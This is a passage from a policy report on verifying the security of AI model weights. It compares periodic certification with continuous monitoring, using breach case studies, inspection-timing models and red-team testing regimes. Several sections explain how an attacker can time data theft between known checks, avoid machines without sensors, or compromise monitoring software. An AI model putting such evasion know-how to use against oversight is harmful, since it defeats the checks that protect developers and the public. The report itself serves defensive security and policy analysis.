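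These dwell times make the copying figures much more worrying. If the detection rate is constant, a median dwell time of 122 days corresponds to a mean of 176 days. The table gives the chance of detecting the theft of a two-terabyte model while it is being copied.

| Average time to detection | 100 megabits per second (1.9 days) | 10 megabits per second (18.5 days) | 1 megabit per second (185 days) |
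|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 17% | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| 176 days (from the espionage median) | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 393 days (BRICKSTORM average) | 0.5% | 5% | 38% |

Copying the weights has to take about three times the average detection time for the developer to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the theft before it finishes. A developer that needed 393 days to find an intruder would have to limit outbound data to roughly 20 kilobytes per second.

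The table counts only the days of copying, so it understates the chance of detection. An intruder normally has to find the weights and gain access to them first, and the developer can notice the intrusion during that time. If this preparation takes 60 days and detection takes 176 days on average, the chance of catching the intruder before the 1.9-day copy is complete rises from 1 per cent to 30 per cent, so most of the opportunity to stop a fast theft comes before copying begins.

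Reporting deadlines matter much less than detection on this timescale. US defence contractors have 72 hours to report an incident, which is less than 1 per cent of BRICKSTORM's average dwell time.

### What a predictable date is worth to a negligent firm

A firm that knows when it will be inspected can neglect its safeguards for most of the cycle and repair them shortly before the inspection. Companies schedule their own outside CMMC assessments, so they know the date.

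US nursing homes provide the best evidence of how firms respond to periodic inspections, because they report staffing for every day of the year. Inspectors arrive unannounced but only about once a year, and 74 per cent of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes put in less effort just after an inspection and more as the next one approached, and that patients were more likely to die when effort was low.

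The same economists modelled the homes' behaviour to estimate the effect of changing when inspections happen. Making inspections fully unpredictable, without adding any, would save 10 per cent more lives than the current system, about the same gain as from carrying out 10 per cent more inspections. Extra inspections would also do more good if their timing was unpredictable. However, regulators would have 2.7 per cent less information about quality in an average week, because random timing leaves some homes unvisited for longer.

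The nursing-home comparison probably fits staffed work such as log review better than it fits hardware, because a firm can cut security staff between visits more easily than it can dismantle a locked server room. The nursing-home inspections were also unannounced. A firm that books its own assessment has more opportunity to prepare, so the effect could be larger.

Inspection results can still be useful when the inspected party has prepared for the visit. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, concluded that inspection ratings were unlikely to reflect a nursing home's absolute quality but did predict which homes were better than others. That helps a family choose a home, but it is less useful for model weights, because the certificate has to establish that security reaches a certain level, and a developer can be better than others without reaching it.

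### What it is worth to a thief

A thief can use a known date more directly, by starting just after one check and leaving before the next. *FlipIt* models this problem as a mathematical game in which an attacker and a defender compete for a resource such as a password or a server. Either player can seize it at any time, but each move lowers that player's score, and neither can see who holds the resource until making a move.

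If the defender resets all passwords every 30 days, an attacker who learns the schedule can break in immediately after each reset and hold the system nearly all the time. If the resets come at random, still every 30 days on average, an attacker who breaks in just as often, at regular intervals, holds the system about 63 per cent of the time. When the waits between resets follow an exponential distribution, a reset is equally likely on every day, however long ago the last one was. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that knowing when the last reset happened then doesn't help the attacker.

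An attacker who holds a system 63 per cent of the time still has more than enough time for a theft that takes two days. The next table applies the comparison to copying. It assumes that the thief starts just after a check, that a check always catches a copy in progress, and that a check finds nothing once the thief has left.

| Copying time | Fixed date, every three years | Random, every three years on average | Fixed date, monthly | Random, monthly on average |
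|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 days | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 6% |
| 18.5 days | 0% | 2% | 0% | 46% |
| 185 days | 0% | 16% | 100% | 99.8% |

Unpredictable timing helps most when copying the weights takes only slightly less time than the gap between checks. It does little for visits every three years, which are too rare to catch a quick thief whatever their timing. With monthly checks and a copy that takes 18.5 days, it raises the chance of catching the thief from zero to nearly even. FedRAMP 20x's three-day cycle has the same weakness, because a thief who knew the schedule could fit a 1.9-day copy between two checks. Randomising the start time of an automated check takes almost no effort.

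### The cost of surprise, and how to schedule it

When nobody is trying to exploit the schedule, faults last longer on average under random timing than under fixed timing. With perfect checks at fixed three-year intervals, a fault that appears at a random time lasts 18 months on average. With exponential timing and the same average interval, it lasts 36 months, because more faults begin during the long gaps than during the short ones. This difference is T/2 at any value of p. *FlipIt* similarly shows that regular moves from a random starting point are the defender's best choice against an attacker who does not react to them. Fixed intervals are therefore better for finding honest mistakes such as configuration drift, and random ones are better for finding people who time their actions to avoid the checks.

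An authority can shorten the delay by combining scheduled assessments with a randomly timed visit. Suppose it carries out a perfect assessment every three years and one perfect visit in between. If the thief knows the visit's date, the authority should visit halfway through, which leaves a worst-case delay of 18 months. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* works out the best random timing for an inspector who has a fixed number of visits and wants to limit the worst expected loss. If the loss grows in proportion to the delay, timing the one visit this way reduces the longest average delay a thief can achieve from 18 months to about 13, provided the thief cannot tell whether the visit has already happened.

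Keeping that secret from the inspected firm is hard, since its staff will notice an inspector in the building. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover and faces an opponent who can count the visits. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use over two years, and being caught costs the firm as much as a successful violation gains it. If the inspector visits in the first year, the firm can violate in the second without being inspected. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first year with probability one third, and otherwise to save the visit for the second. A rule of "one surprise inspection per year" has the same flaw, because a firm inspected in January knows it won't be inspected again that year.

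The inspector does even better by committing in advance to the probability of a visit, which gives the firm a reason to obey the rules for as long as any visits remain. An authority should therefore publish that probability but keep the dates secret, and avoid a fixed quota of visits that a firm can tell is running out.

Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, modeled a regulator that wants a firm both to comply and to report when it fails to, and found that regular, predictable inspections worked better than random ones. Their result applies to the part of weight security that relies on a developer disclosing its own lapses, such as a failed logging server. It does not apply to catching a spy inside the network, who will never disclose anything. A regime could sensibly schedule its reviews of a developer's disclosures in advance and keep its searches for intruders unannounced.

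## What does the record show about certified organisations?

The value of a security check depends on how often it finds the problems that exist. In a few industries, auditors and researchers have measured this by re-examining organisations that had declared themselves secure or had passed someone else's assessment.

### Organisations that vouched for themselves

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) found deficiencies at all nine contractors whose safeguards it examined. The US Secretary of Defense had requested the audit in 2018, before CMMC, when contractors mostly vouched for their own security. The auditors began with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million, then dropped 17 whose contracts had expired or that held no sensitive unclassified information on their own networks. They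 assessed the remaining nine and a tenth that an earlier audit had criticised, but discussed one of the ten only for a security incident.

| Weakness | Contractors |
|---|---|
| Systems that locked too late or allowed too many failed logins | 8 |
| No consistent multifactor login | 7 |
| Weak passwords | 7 |
| Slow repair of known vulnerabilities | 6 |
| Poor protection of information on removable media, such as USB drives | 6 |
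| Staff with more access than their jobs required | 3 |
| No proper activity reports, or no review of them | 3 |

The figure for multifactor login may be too low, since the detailed findings name nine contractors. An administrator at one of them told the auditors that multifactor login was a financial hardship for small businesses, although the contract required it. Another company thought its locked building made multifactor login unnecessary. An outsider who asked to watch an employee log in would have found the gap at either company within minutes.

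The auditors did not choose the sample at random, so the result does not give a failure rate for all 12,075 contractors. Even in a random sample, nine failures out of nine would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as 72 per cent. But the result is consistent with the inspector general's 2022 review of research contractors and with the MORSE case.

The tenth contractor's incident shows that detecting a problem does not protect information unless someone acts on it. The company identified a spill of classified information into unclassified systems, but neither it nor the responsible defence agency acted promptly. The information stayed unprotected on a commercial cloud service and a webmail server for almost two years. The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended that the department validate contractors' compliance at least once a year, but CMMC later set the interval at three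 years.

Audits in health care covered more organisations but checked them less thoroughly. In 2016 and 2017 the US health department, HHS, audited 166 "covered entities" (mainly health-care providers and insurers) and 41 businesses that handle data for them. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, required them all to analyse and manage risks to patient data. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), these were desk audits, in which officials reviewed documents and scored each organisation from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (no serious attempt). The officials examined the risk analyses of 63 covered entities and all 41 businesses.

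Most of the audited organisations failed on both risk analysis and risk management (HHS, 2020). Healthcare Innovation's *OCR HIPAA Audit Report Highlights Risk Management Shortcomings* (2020) reports that 94 per cent of covered entities and 88 per cent of business associates failed on risk management. Some may have failed only on paperwork, because a desk audit can mark down a hospital that manages its risks well but writes little down. It can also pass a hospital with excellent documents but unsecured servers. The audits are therefore good evidence that organisations neglect duties nobody checks, but they do not reliably show how secure the systems were.

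More recent evidence on defence contractors comes from two industry surveys, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, that appeared in August, a month after the department suspended outside assessments. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on both surveys. The headline finding matches the older audits, but both companies sell compliance help to contractors and benefit from a gap between confidence and proof. It would take a new audit by the inspector general to show whether contractors have improved since 2019.

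### Automated scans of online shops

The payment card industry has required automated outside checks for years. Any shop that takes card payments online must meet a standard called PCI DSS. Every quarter it fills in a questionnaire about itself and passes a remote scan by a commercial scanning company. A shop may also need an on-site assessor, but only if it handles more than a million card transactions a year. The US retailer Target was marked as compliant when it lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013.

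Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how good the scans were by building a fake shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A remote scanner could in principle find 29 of them, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those 29 before certification. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of them approved by the industry's standards council. After each scan, they fixed only what the company required and ordered another, until the shop passed.

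| Scanner | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 (same scanning system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six companies certified a shop that still had serious flaws. They missed some of the flaws and passed the shop despite finding others. Every scanner detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have been an automatic failure, but only two companies required a repair. The researchers numbered the scanners instead of naming them because some companies' terms forbid customers to publish test results, which may be one reason such evidence is scarce.

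The scanners also tended to miss the same flaws. All of them missed seven of the 29, including two that let an attacker send commands to the database through a login form. A shop that bought all six scans would have found 22 flaws, only one more than with the best scan alone. If the five separate scanning systems had missed flaws independently, the expected number missed by all five would have been about 0.5.

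This is the blind-spot problem from the dwell-time calculations, measured on real products. Scanning daily instead of quarterly would find the 22 flaws sooner but would still miss the other seven. The overlap also suggests that the second automated method FedRAMP 20x requires at Class C adds little if it works much like the first. Pairing a scan with a person who reads the code or tries to break in should add more.

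Rahaman and colleagues then examined 1,203 live shops, using 17 tests chosen not to disrupt them. They found at least one violation at 94 per cent of the shops, and at least one that should have blocked certification at 86 per cent. The most common fault in the second group, found at 63 per cent of shops, was a missing check on program code loaded from other websites. An attacker can exploit this only with some effort, so the 86 per cent figure makes the shops look less secure than they were. Fourteen per cent allowed sensitive information to travel unencrypted, and 5 per cent left a database port open to the internet.

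The researchers also did not see the shops' certificates. They assumed that the shops had passed their scans because banks require it, but some banks may not have read the reports. Either way, the scheme let through shops that it should have stopped. The tests date from 2019, and the scanners may have improved since.

The longest of the shops' questionnaires has 340 questions, of which a scanner could verify 31, or 9 per cent. For the rest, a small shop's certificate relied on the shop's own answers.

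Two features of this industry would carry over to AI. Shops choose and pay the scanning company, so it has the same reason to be lenient as a CMMC assessor. The standards council counters this by testing scanners on its own flawed test sites before approving them. The idea is sound, but the four approved companies had presumably passed, and their results on the fake shop suggest that passing a known test is easier than finding unfamiliar flaws. The council told the researchers that it keeps changing its tests to stop companies from gaming them. A regulator that relied on automated evidence from AI developers would also need to vary its tests, by planting faults that were new to the developer's tools and counting how many the tools caught.

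### The theft of officials' email from Microsoft

Chinese spies broke into Microsoft's cloud email in May and June 2023, when it was a FedRAMP-authorised service subject to continuous monitoring. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is unusually thorough, because the board, a US government panel, interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's full cooperation. The spies, a group known as Storm-0558, got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. Their victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

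The intruders had a signing key, the secret Microsoft's systems use to sign the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. With it they could forge passes without anyone's password. Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused a large outage, and it had no alarm for keys that were too old. Because of a separate flaw, the email system for organisations also accepted passes signed with the consumer key.

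The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the theft. On 15 June 2023 the department's security staff saw unusual access to its email. The next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. It compared the programs opening each mailbox with the usual pattern. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but staff investigated and called Microsoft. Microsoft took another ten days to discover that someone was forging authentication tokens.

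Big Yellow Taxi depended on a log of every access to a mailbox, which Microsoft supplied only to customers who bought a more expensive licence. Few other victims had this log. Microsoft had never collected it for the Commerce Department, so investigators could not fully reconstruct what the intruders had done there. CISA later concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving traces in the log, but few of the organisations with access to it analysed it in detail.

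The State Department caught the spies through continuous monitoring, but it was watching behaviour, while FedRAMP's monthly scans look for missing patches. The department's own secrets were also at risk. FedRAMP's scans had little chance of catching the spies, because a key that is too old is not a software flaw, and the fault that let the key open government mailboxes was not yet on any list of known flaws.

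The Cyber Safety Review Board also found that government compliance requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management". Other large cloud providers had better defences anyway. Google, for example, kept a record of the passes it issued wherever it could, so that it could spot a forged one. A certificate based on those requirements could not have shown an agency which providers had such defences.

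Nobody knows how or when the key left Microsoft. The company investigated 46 hypotheses but lacked the logs to determine which was right. In September 2023 it published an account that traced the key to a file saved during a system crash. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but did not correct the account until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. An authority that relies on companies' incident reports should expect some first explanations to be wrong, even when the company cooperates.

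A signing key is the closest well-documented parallel to model weights, since a thief can copy either and leave the original in place. The owner of the stolen key could not say when in a seven-year period the theft happened. Weights are large enough that a cap on outgoing data can slow a thief, whereas a key fits in a single message. They are also less likely to pass through a crash file unnoticed.

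In other respects, stolen weights are a worse problem than the stolen key. Microsoft could cancel the key once it knew of the theft, but a developer can't cancel stolen weights. The spies also had to use the key on Microsoft's own systems, where a customer, the State Department, could see them, while someone who has stolen weights can run them on another computer without returning to the developer's network. An AI developer's customers couldn't detect the theft as the State Department did, because they see only the model's answers and have no log of who reads the weights.

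The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that FedRAMP regularly re-examine old authorisations, convene experts for special reviews in high-impact situations, and require providers to give customers access logs at no extra charge. It also wanted providers to log all access to their most powerful keys and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use plus at least two years. Under the same rule for weights, developers would keep every access record from the end of training until at least two years after the model is retired, far longer than the usual 90 days.

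This is only one case, and the Board investigated it because it went badly, so it cannot show how often authorised providers suffer intrusions or how many attacks FedRAMP's requirements have stopped.

### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

The best-known evidence in favour of certification comes from Britain's Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme built on five groups of basic technical controls. The ordinary certificate requires a light assessment, in which an organisation assesses itself and a certifier verifies the answers. For the "Plus" version, an outsider also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Certificates last a year, so both versions are point-in-time assessments.

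In a speech published as the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister said that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely than others to make an insurance claim, and that this proved the scheme worked. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80 per cent.

Careful organisations may be both more likely to get certified and less likely to need their insurance, so a difference in claims may reflect selection rather than the effect of certification. Certified organisations are unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, or about 0.6 per cent, held a certificate in February 2024.

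Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. A 92 per cent reduction means that uncertified organisations claim 12.5 times as often as certified ones. If certification itself did nothing, careless organisations would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones, and carelessness would have to be at least 12.5 times as common among the uncertified. If careless organisations claimed only five times as often, certification would still have to cut claims by 60 per cent to produce the reported figure, even if every certified organisation were careful and every uncertified one careless. So it is reasonable to think that the scheme, or the controls it requires, does some good.

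That argument does not account for differences in the insurance itself. CyberSmart notes that many certifiers include cover with the certificate, often free. An organisation that received its policy this way may be less likely to claim than one that bought cover because it expected to need it, and may even forget it has a policy. Without claims data adjusted for policy type and for the organisation's size and sector, nobody can tell how much of the 92 per cent this explains.

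Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. Of the holders, 82 per cent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme, though the evaluators acknowledged that holders might be overconfident or might have been more inclined towards security to begin with. If the holders are right, they make fewer claims because of the controls, and certification itself adds little. Holders rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the other organisations. The scheme may have raised their concern, or it may have attracted organisations that were already concerned.

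This is little evidence of protection against spies, because Cyber Essentials targets common internet attacks that use readily available tools, roughly the bottom of RAND's scale. Controls that stop most of those attacks can cut insurance claims sharply without delaying a more skilled attacker. For an AI developer, the insurance data support requiring basic controls and checking them every year, but they don't show whether any of the checks would work against a state.

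### Allegations of manufactured evidence

Many companies now use software to collect the evidence for their certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous group accused one supplier, Delve, of making up the evidence. Delve, a US startup valued at $300 million, helped customers obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor describes and judges a company's security controls. Corporate Compliance Insights describes the accusers as former customers working from a leaked spreadsheet. They examined 494 of these reports and alleged that 493 were nearly identical.

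*Delve*, published under the name DeepDelver, also alleges that Delve gave customers fabricated records of board meetings and tests, and wrote the conclusions for auditors who signed without checking. Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could well explain matching paragraphs, since many companies use the same cloud services in the same way, but not fabricated meeting records, if that allegation is true. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the allegations as unproven and warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may themselves be liable.

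Whatever the truth about Delve, customers want certificates quickly, and compliance software companies compete on speed. If a software company also steers customers to an auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy. Automation raises the stakes because a dishonest evidence platform could corrupt hundreds of certificates at once, whereas a dishonest contractor can falsify only its own score. A FedRAMP 20x assessor who reads the platform's code properly should notice a script that reports success without testing anything, but an assessor who depends on the platform for business might not look.

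### Why nobody can yet say which model prevents more breaches

Independent checkers repeatedly found failures at defence contractors, hospitals and online shops that the organisations had not reported themselves. This is a good reason to include outside checks in any regime for protecting model weights. It does not show how often those checks should happen, because none of these studies compares breach rates under point-in-time assessment and continuous monitoring. RAND said in 2025 that public data do not show which regimes work best.

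Counts of reported breaches would mislead, because closer monitoring can detect more break-ins. If two groups of companies each suffered ten break-ins a year, the group under continuous monitoring might notice six, while the group assessed every three years might notice two. The better-monitored group would then appear to have three times as many breaches. A fair comparison would need a measure that does not depend on victims noticing the break-ins, such as stolen files that turn up elsewhere, or the results of identical surprise attacks by authorised testers on both groups.

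A study comparing the two regimes would also need many companies. If 5 per cent suffer a serious breach each year, a one-year study would need about 900 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one regime halves the rate. The defence industry is large enough, and CMMC's phased introduction might have provided such a study if the US defence department had randomly assigned companies to the early and late phases and tested both groups. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, too few for a count of thefts to settle the question for them. The evidence will have to come from testing the checks, as Rahaman and colleagues did when they planted 35 flaws and counted how many the scanners found.

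## Could either model reveal a state attacker who adapts to it?

A patient state attacker can study security checks before choosing how to get past them. CMMC's requirements and FedRAMP's checking cycles are public, and a state can buy the same scanners its targets use and practise until the scanners detect nothing. Defenders sometimes catch such an attacker anyway, as the State Department did in 2023. But CMMC and FedRAMP mostly measure whether controls are present and working, not whether those controls would stop a particular attacker.

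### How a capable state gets past both

A vulnerability scanner can't find a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that only the attacker knows about. A developer could install every available patch, pass every scan and still be open to attack.

Some attackers don't need a software flaw. An intruder with an employee's stolen login can use the same administrative tools as the staff, and most of what they do looks like ordinary work. Every control may be working as described, because the account is authorised. A state can also get in through a supplier of software, equipment or maintenance, whose own security may be outside the scope of the assessment.

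The monitoring system can give an attacker a way in, because the software that collects evidence often has wide access to the machines it monitors. An attacker who controls that software can hide from it and may learn what the defenders are looking for. Continuous monitoring is more exposed to this risk than an occasional visit, but an assessor who relies on logs from the same software has the same problem.

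Coverage figures mean less against an attacker who adapts. Suppose sensors cover 98 per cent of a developer's machines. An intruder who lands on a machine at random has a 2 per cent chance of avoiding them, but one who learns which machines lack sensors can avoid them every time. The BRICKSTORM attackers chose devices that lacked sensors.

Required controls are still worth having because they block the easy attacks, and a state that has to use up a secret flaw on each attempt will probably make fewer attempts.

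The State Department caught its intruders with a detection rule its own staff had written, and the intruders presumably had no copy to practise against. A certifier could preserve this advantage by publishing the results developers must achieve and letting them keep their detection rules secret. FedRAMP 20x's loosely worded indicators allow this, although the evidence providers share could reveal some of the rules.

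### Attacks that regulators require

Staging an attack is a more direct way to find out whether a real attacker would fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary force attacks a nuclear site with simulated weapons and the guards try to stop it. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025.

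Major banks in the European Union undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which professional testers imitate the attackers most likely to target each bank. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out the method. DORA, the EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms, requires these tests for firms that authorities select, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) gives the detailed rules.

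| | Force-on-force exercises | TIBER-EU and DORA tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | A mock adversary force, using scenarios written by NRC inspectors | Testers whom the bank selects, subject to the authority's objection |
| Intelligence | A set description of the attacker, site visits, past inspections and advice from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command | An outside firm's report on the bank's likely attackers and exposed weaknesses |
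| Whether the defenders know | Yes | No, apart from a small control team |
| Frequency | Every three years, with two exercises per inspection | At least every three years under DORA, with at least 12 weeks of active testing |
| What counts as failure | The site does not show that it can carry out its protective strategy effectively | No pass or fail, but testers record which targets they reached |
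| What follows | Stopgap measures where needed, then lasting repairs | A replay of the attack, a repair plan and an attestation |

The DORA interval comes from the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow. Both kinds of test are about as infrequent as a CMMC assessment. A FedRAMP 20x provider at Class C runs its automated checks about 365 times in three years, but none of those checks involves a person trying to break in, so a periodic check can be more demanding than a continuous one.

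### What the nuclear exercises test

The NRC's design-basis threat lists the characteristics, equipment and tactics of the attacker that a site must be able to withstand. At a power plant, the mock attackers try to reach enough safety equipment to cause a release of radiation. Two fuel facilities must also guard against the theft of nuclear material, which is a closer parallel to the theft of model weights.

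Each site uses a second guard force for the exercise while its normal one stays on duty. The guards in the second force know an attack is coming, so the exercise measures how well they respond at their best but can't show whether they would notice an intruder they weren't expecting.

In 2025 the NRC held 33 exercises and judged 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal. In the marginal exercise, the guards lost part of a set of targets but stopped the attackers before the whole set was lost. Eight exercises were ineffective from 2018 to 2025, and the NRC classed the resulting findings as having "very low" security significance. Such findings need no further regulatory action once the site has corrected the problem. The exercises are therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but a certificate for model weights would need a rule, set in advance, on whether a successful simulated theft suspends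 it.

Power plants also report every quarter how much of the time their intrusion detection systems are available. A plant could do well on this measure and badly on the exercise, or the reverse, because the measure covers only whether the alarms are on, while the exercise tests whether an attacker can beat the defence they are part of.

After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to stop running the exercises and instead observe a single one that the plant conducts itself, so that plants find their own deficiencies. But a plant that designs its own attack has a reason to choose one it can repel, and the NRC's observers would have to recognise a weak scenario.

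The tests on banks are a better precedent for AI developers than these exercises, which simulate armed assaults, because a thief could copy model weights over a network. Nuclear plants have had more trouble with network security than with other kinds of security. In 2025, cybersecurity inspections made up only 26 of the 285 inspection procedures that the NRC completed, but they produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants.

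### What happens when testers attack a bank

After the authority notifies a bank that it must hold a test, the bank sets up a small control team and keeps the test secret from everyone else, including its security staff. An outside intelligence firm typically spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and what they could find out about it. The control team's leader then selects at least three attack scenarios. Under TIBER-EU, at least one must involve a breach of confidential information, the category weight theft would fall into.

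The testers attack the bank's live systems and try to reach agreed targets, called flags. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login or information about the network. The ECB allows this because a real attacker may have months to prepare and no legal or ethical limits. A leg-up can't give the testers direct access to the flag or switch off a safeguard.

Leg-ups would be especially useful at an AI developer. Testers could start with an ordinary researcher's account and try to reach the weights from there. This would test the inner defences even if the outer ones held, and the testers would not need to find the kind of secret flaw that a state might know about.

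Afterwards, the testers and the bank's security staff each write a report, and the two groups replay the attack together. The authority then attests that the bank carried out the test properly, not that its defences held. The ECB rejects a pass mark because it wants banks to learn from the test. The European Commission also encourages authorities to keep the officials who manage a test from supervising the same bank during the test.

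A good argument for this approach is that a bank that could lose its licence over the result would have a strong reason to hire weak testers. DORA's rules require the testers' manager to have at least five years' experience and at least two other testers to have two years each. A certifier of model weights would still need to know whether the testers reached the flag. It could avoid some of the bad incentives by choosing the testers itself and penalising developers mainly for failing to fix known weaknesses.

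The UK runs a similar scheme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which testers often imitated highly capable state actors. The testers used 469 tactics successfully, about 36 per test. These are steps in an attack, such as getting in or moving between machines, so the total does not show how many firms lost control of a critical system. Testers exploited passwords that staff had stored in spreadsheets. Some firms were poor at detecting data leaving their networks, the ability an AI developer would most need.

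Norway's tests under TIBER had similar results. According to Norges Bank's *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026), firms' internet-facing systems were consistently well protected, but security was sometimes weaker behind them. Firms had also bought expensive security products without adapting them properly to their own networks, which could give them a false sense of security. A test attack that set off no alarm would reveal this problem even if a check had confirmed that the product was installed. These findings come from banks and other financial firms that regulators already supervise closely, so an AI developer should not assume that it would do better.

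### What a developer proves by surviving a test

Three people, the smallest team DORA normally allows, put in about eight person-months over 12 weeks, far less than a state can devote to an attack. Leg-ups make up for some of the missing time but not for missing skill. If the testers don't know a technique, their failure to break in is no evidence that the developer could withstand it.

Testers who rely on public information about attackers may also be imitating mostly those who were detected. Improsec, a security firm writing about Denmark's version of TIBER, points out that this information probably comes mostly from detected operations. DORA lets a bank base one of its scenarios on a threat nobody has yet seen, but this helps only as far as the testers can imagine what a better attacker would do.

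A site can also pass a small number of tests by luck. If a given attack would succeed 30 per cent of the time, a site would repel it twice in a row 49 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the attack succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time, an authority would need to see 29 independent attempts fail. At the NRC's rate of two exercises every three years, that would take more than 40 years.

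An AI developer could get more evidence by breaking a large attack into parts. Over a few weeks, testers could make 29 attempts to move a decoy file past the outflow monitor, and they could run the full attack only once a year. Because the file is a decoy, the testers also wouldn't need the real weights.

An accurate certificate would state the conditions of the test, for example that six testers, given a researcher's login and three months, failed to copy the decoy in spring 2026. That claim is much narrower than "protected against state attackers", but it gives readers some idea of how far to trust the result.

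### Searching for intruders already inside

An adversarial test shows whether someone could get in. To find out whether someone already has, a developer needs threat hunting, in which analysts search a network for intruders without waiting for an alarm. They start with a suspicion, for example that someone is using an administrator's account at odd hours, and look for evidence that would confirm it or rule it out.

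CMMC's Level 3 and RAND's upper security levels already require such searches, but a developer's own staff can do them. An independent team would bring different tools and assumptions, and an intruder who had studied the developer's detection rules would not have studied the team's. The team should collect some of its evidence directly from the machines, because the intruder may have altered the central logs.

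A hunt that finds nothing is reassuring only if the hunters are good at finding intruders, and a certifier could measure their skill. TIBER-EU recommends that testers leave their tools in place until after the replay. Before the tools are removed, the certifier could send in hunters who know nothing about the test. If they found only four of the testers' ten hidden footholds, a clean result from the same hunters elsewhere would be weak evidence.

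Governments can improve both the tests and the hunts, because intelligence agencies may know about methods that no private firm has seen. An agency might recognise a foreign service's tools on a developer's network where a private assessor might see nothing unusual. It might also learn from an intercepted message that the foreign service has obtained a model.

This kind of help has precedents. When the Bank of England launched CBEST, it planned to use threat intelligence from both government and private firms, according to ITPro's *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework*. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) include independent government penetration testing in their strictest model of regulation for AI developers. They also suggest sharing more intelligence with developers even without such regulation.

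An intelligence agency may withhold what it knows to protect a source, or keep quiet about a flaw that it uses in its own operations, so a developer can't treat the agency's silence as a sign that its network is clean. The agency could partly get around this by giving cleared testers a scenario to try without telling them where it came from, but the public would then have to trust a test whose most important details were secret.

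### Does oversight create new targets?

Developers can reasonably object that sharing access and records with outsiders gives spies more people to recruit and more files to steal. An attacker could use a list of unfixed weaknesses to decide where to start, and a detailed monitoring feed to find machines that have no sensors. If a developer and its regulator each have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing the list in a given year, sharing it raises the chance of a leak from 5 to nearly 10 per cent. A regulator that held such lists for every leading developer would be an especially attractive target.

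Existing regimes try to limit this risk. The ECB treats reports from both sides of a test as highly sensitive and requires controls on who can see them and how long they are kept. The European Commission requires banks to assess the risk of giving outside testers access to sensitive information, and requires testers to securely delete any passwords and keys they steal. The NRC withholds the details of its more serious findings from the public so that possible adversaries can't use them.

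One way to answer the objection is to keep the evidence on site. An assessor can read the raw logs on the developer's premises, using equipment that stays there, and leave with only her conclusions. This removes the need for a central store of sensitive records, but it makes frequent checking expensive unless the assessor works there permanently.

A narrow data feed can fill some of the gap between visits. The developer might report how many checks failed without naming the machines, and the ECB already lets authorities ask for reports with machine names and network addresses removed. But a feed that contains less is easier to fake. A daily hash of the logs, like the hashes CMMC requires for assessment evidence, would expose later tampering while revealing almost nothing to a thief.

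A regulator can also limit access to staff who have passed a government background check. These checks reduce the risk that a state recruits an assessor but do not remove it, and they shrink an already small pool of qualified assessors. Assessors should therefore have no more access than their work requires. They rarely need to read the weights, since they can test the protection around a decoy file.

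The objection is strongest against a continuous feed of detailed security data to a central authority, and much weaker against on-site reviews, adversarial tests with decoys, and feeds that carry only hashes and totals. A regulator can usually get the evidence it needs without holding a detailed description of the developer's defences.

### AI shortens the life of a test result

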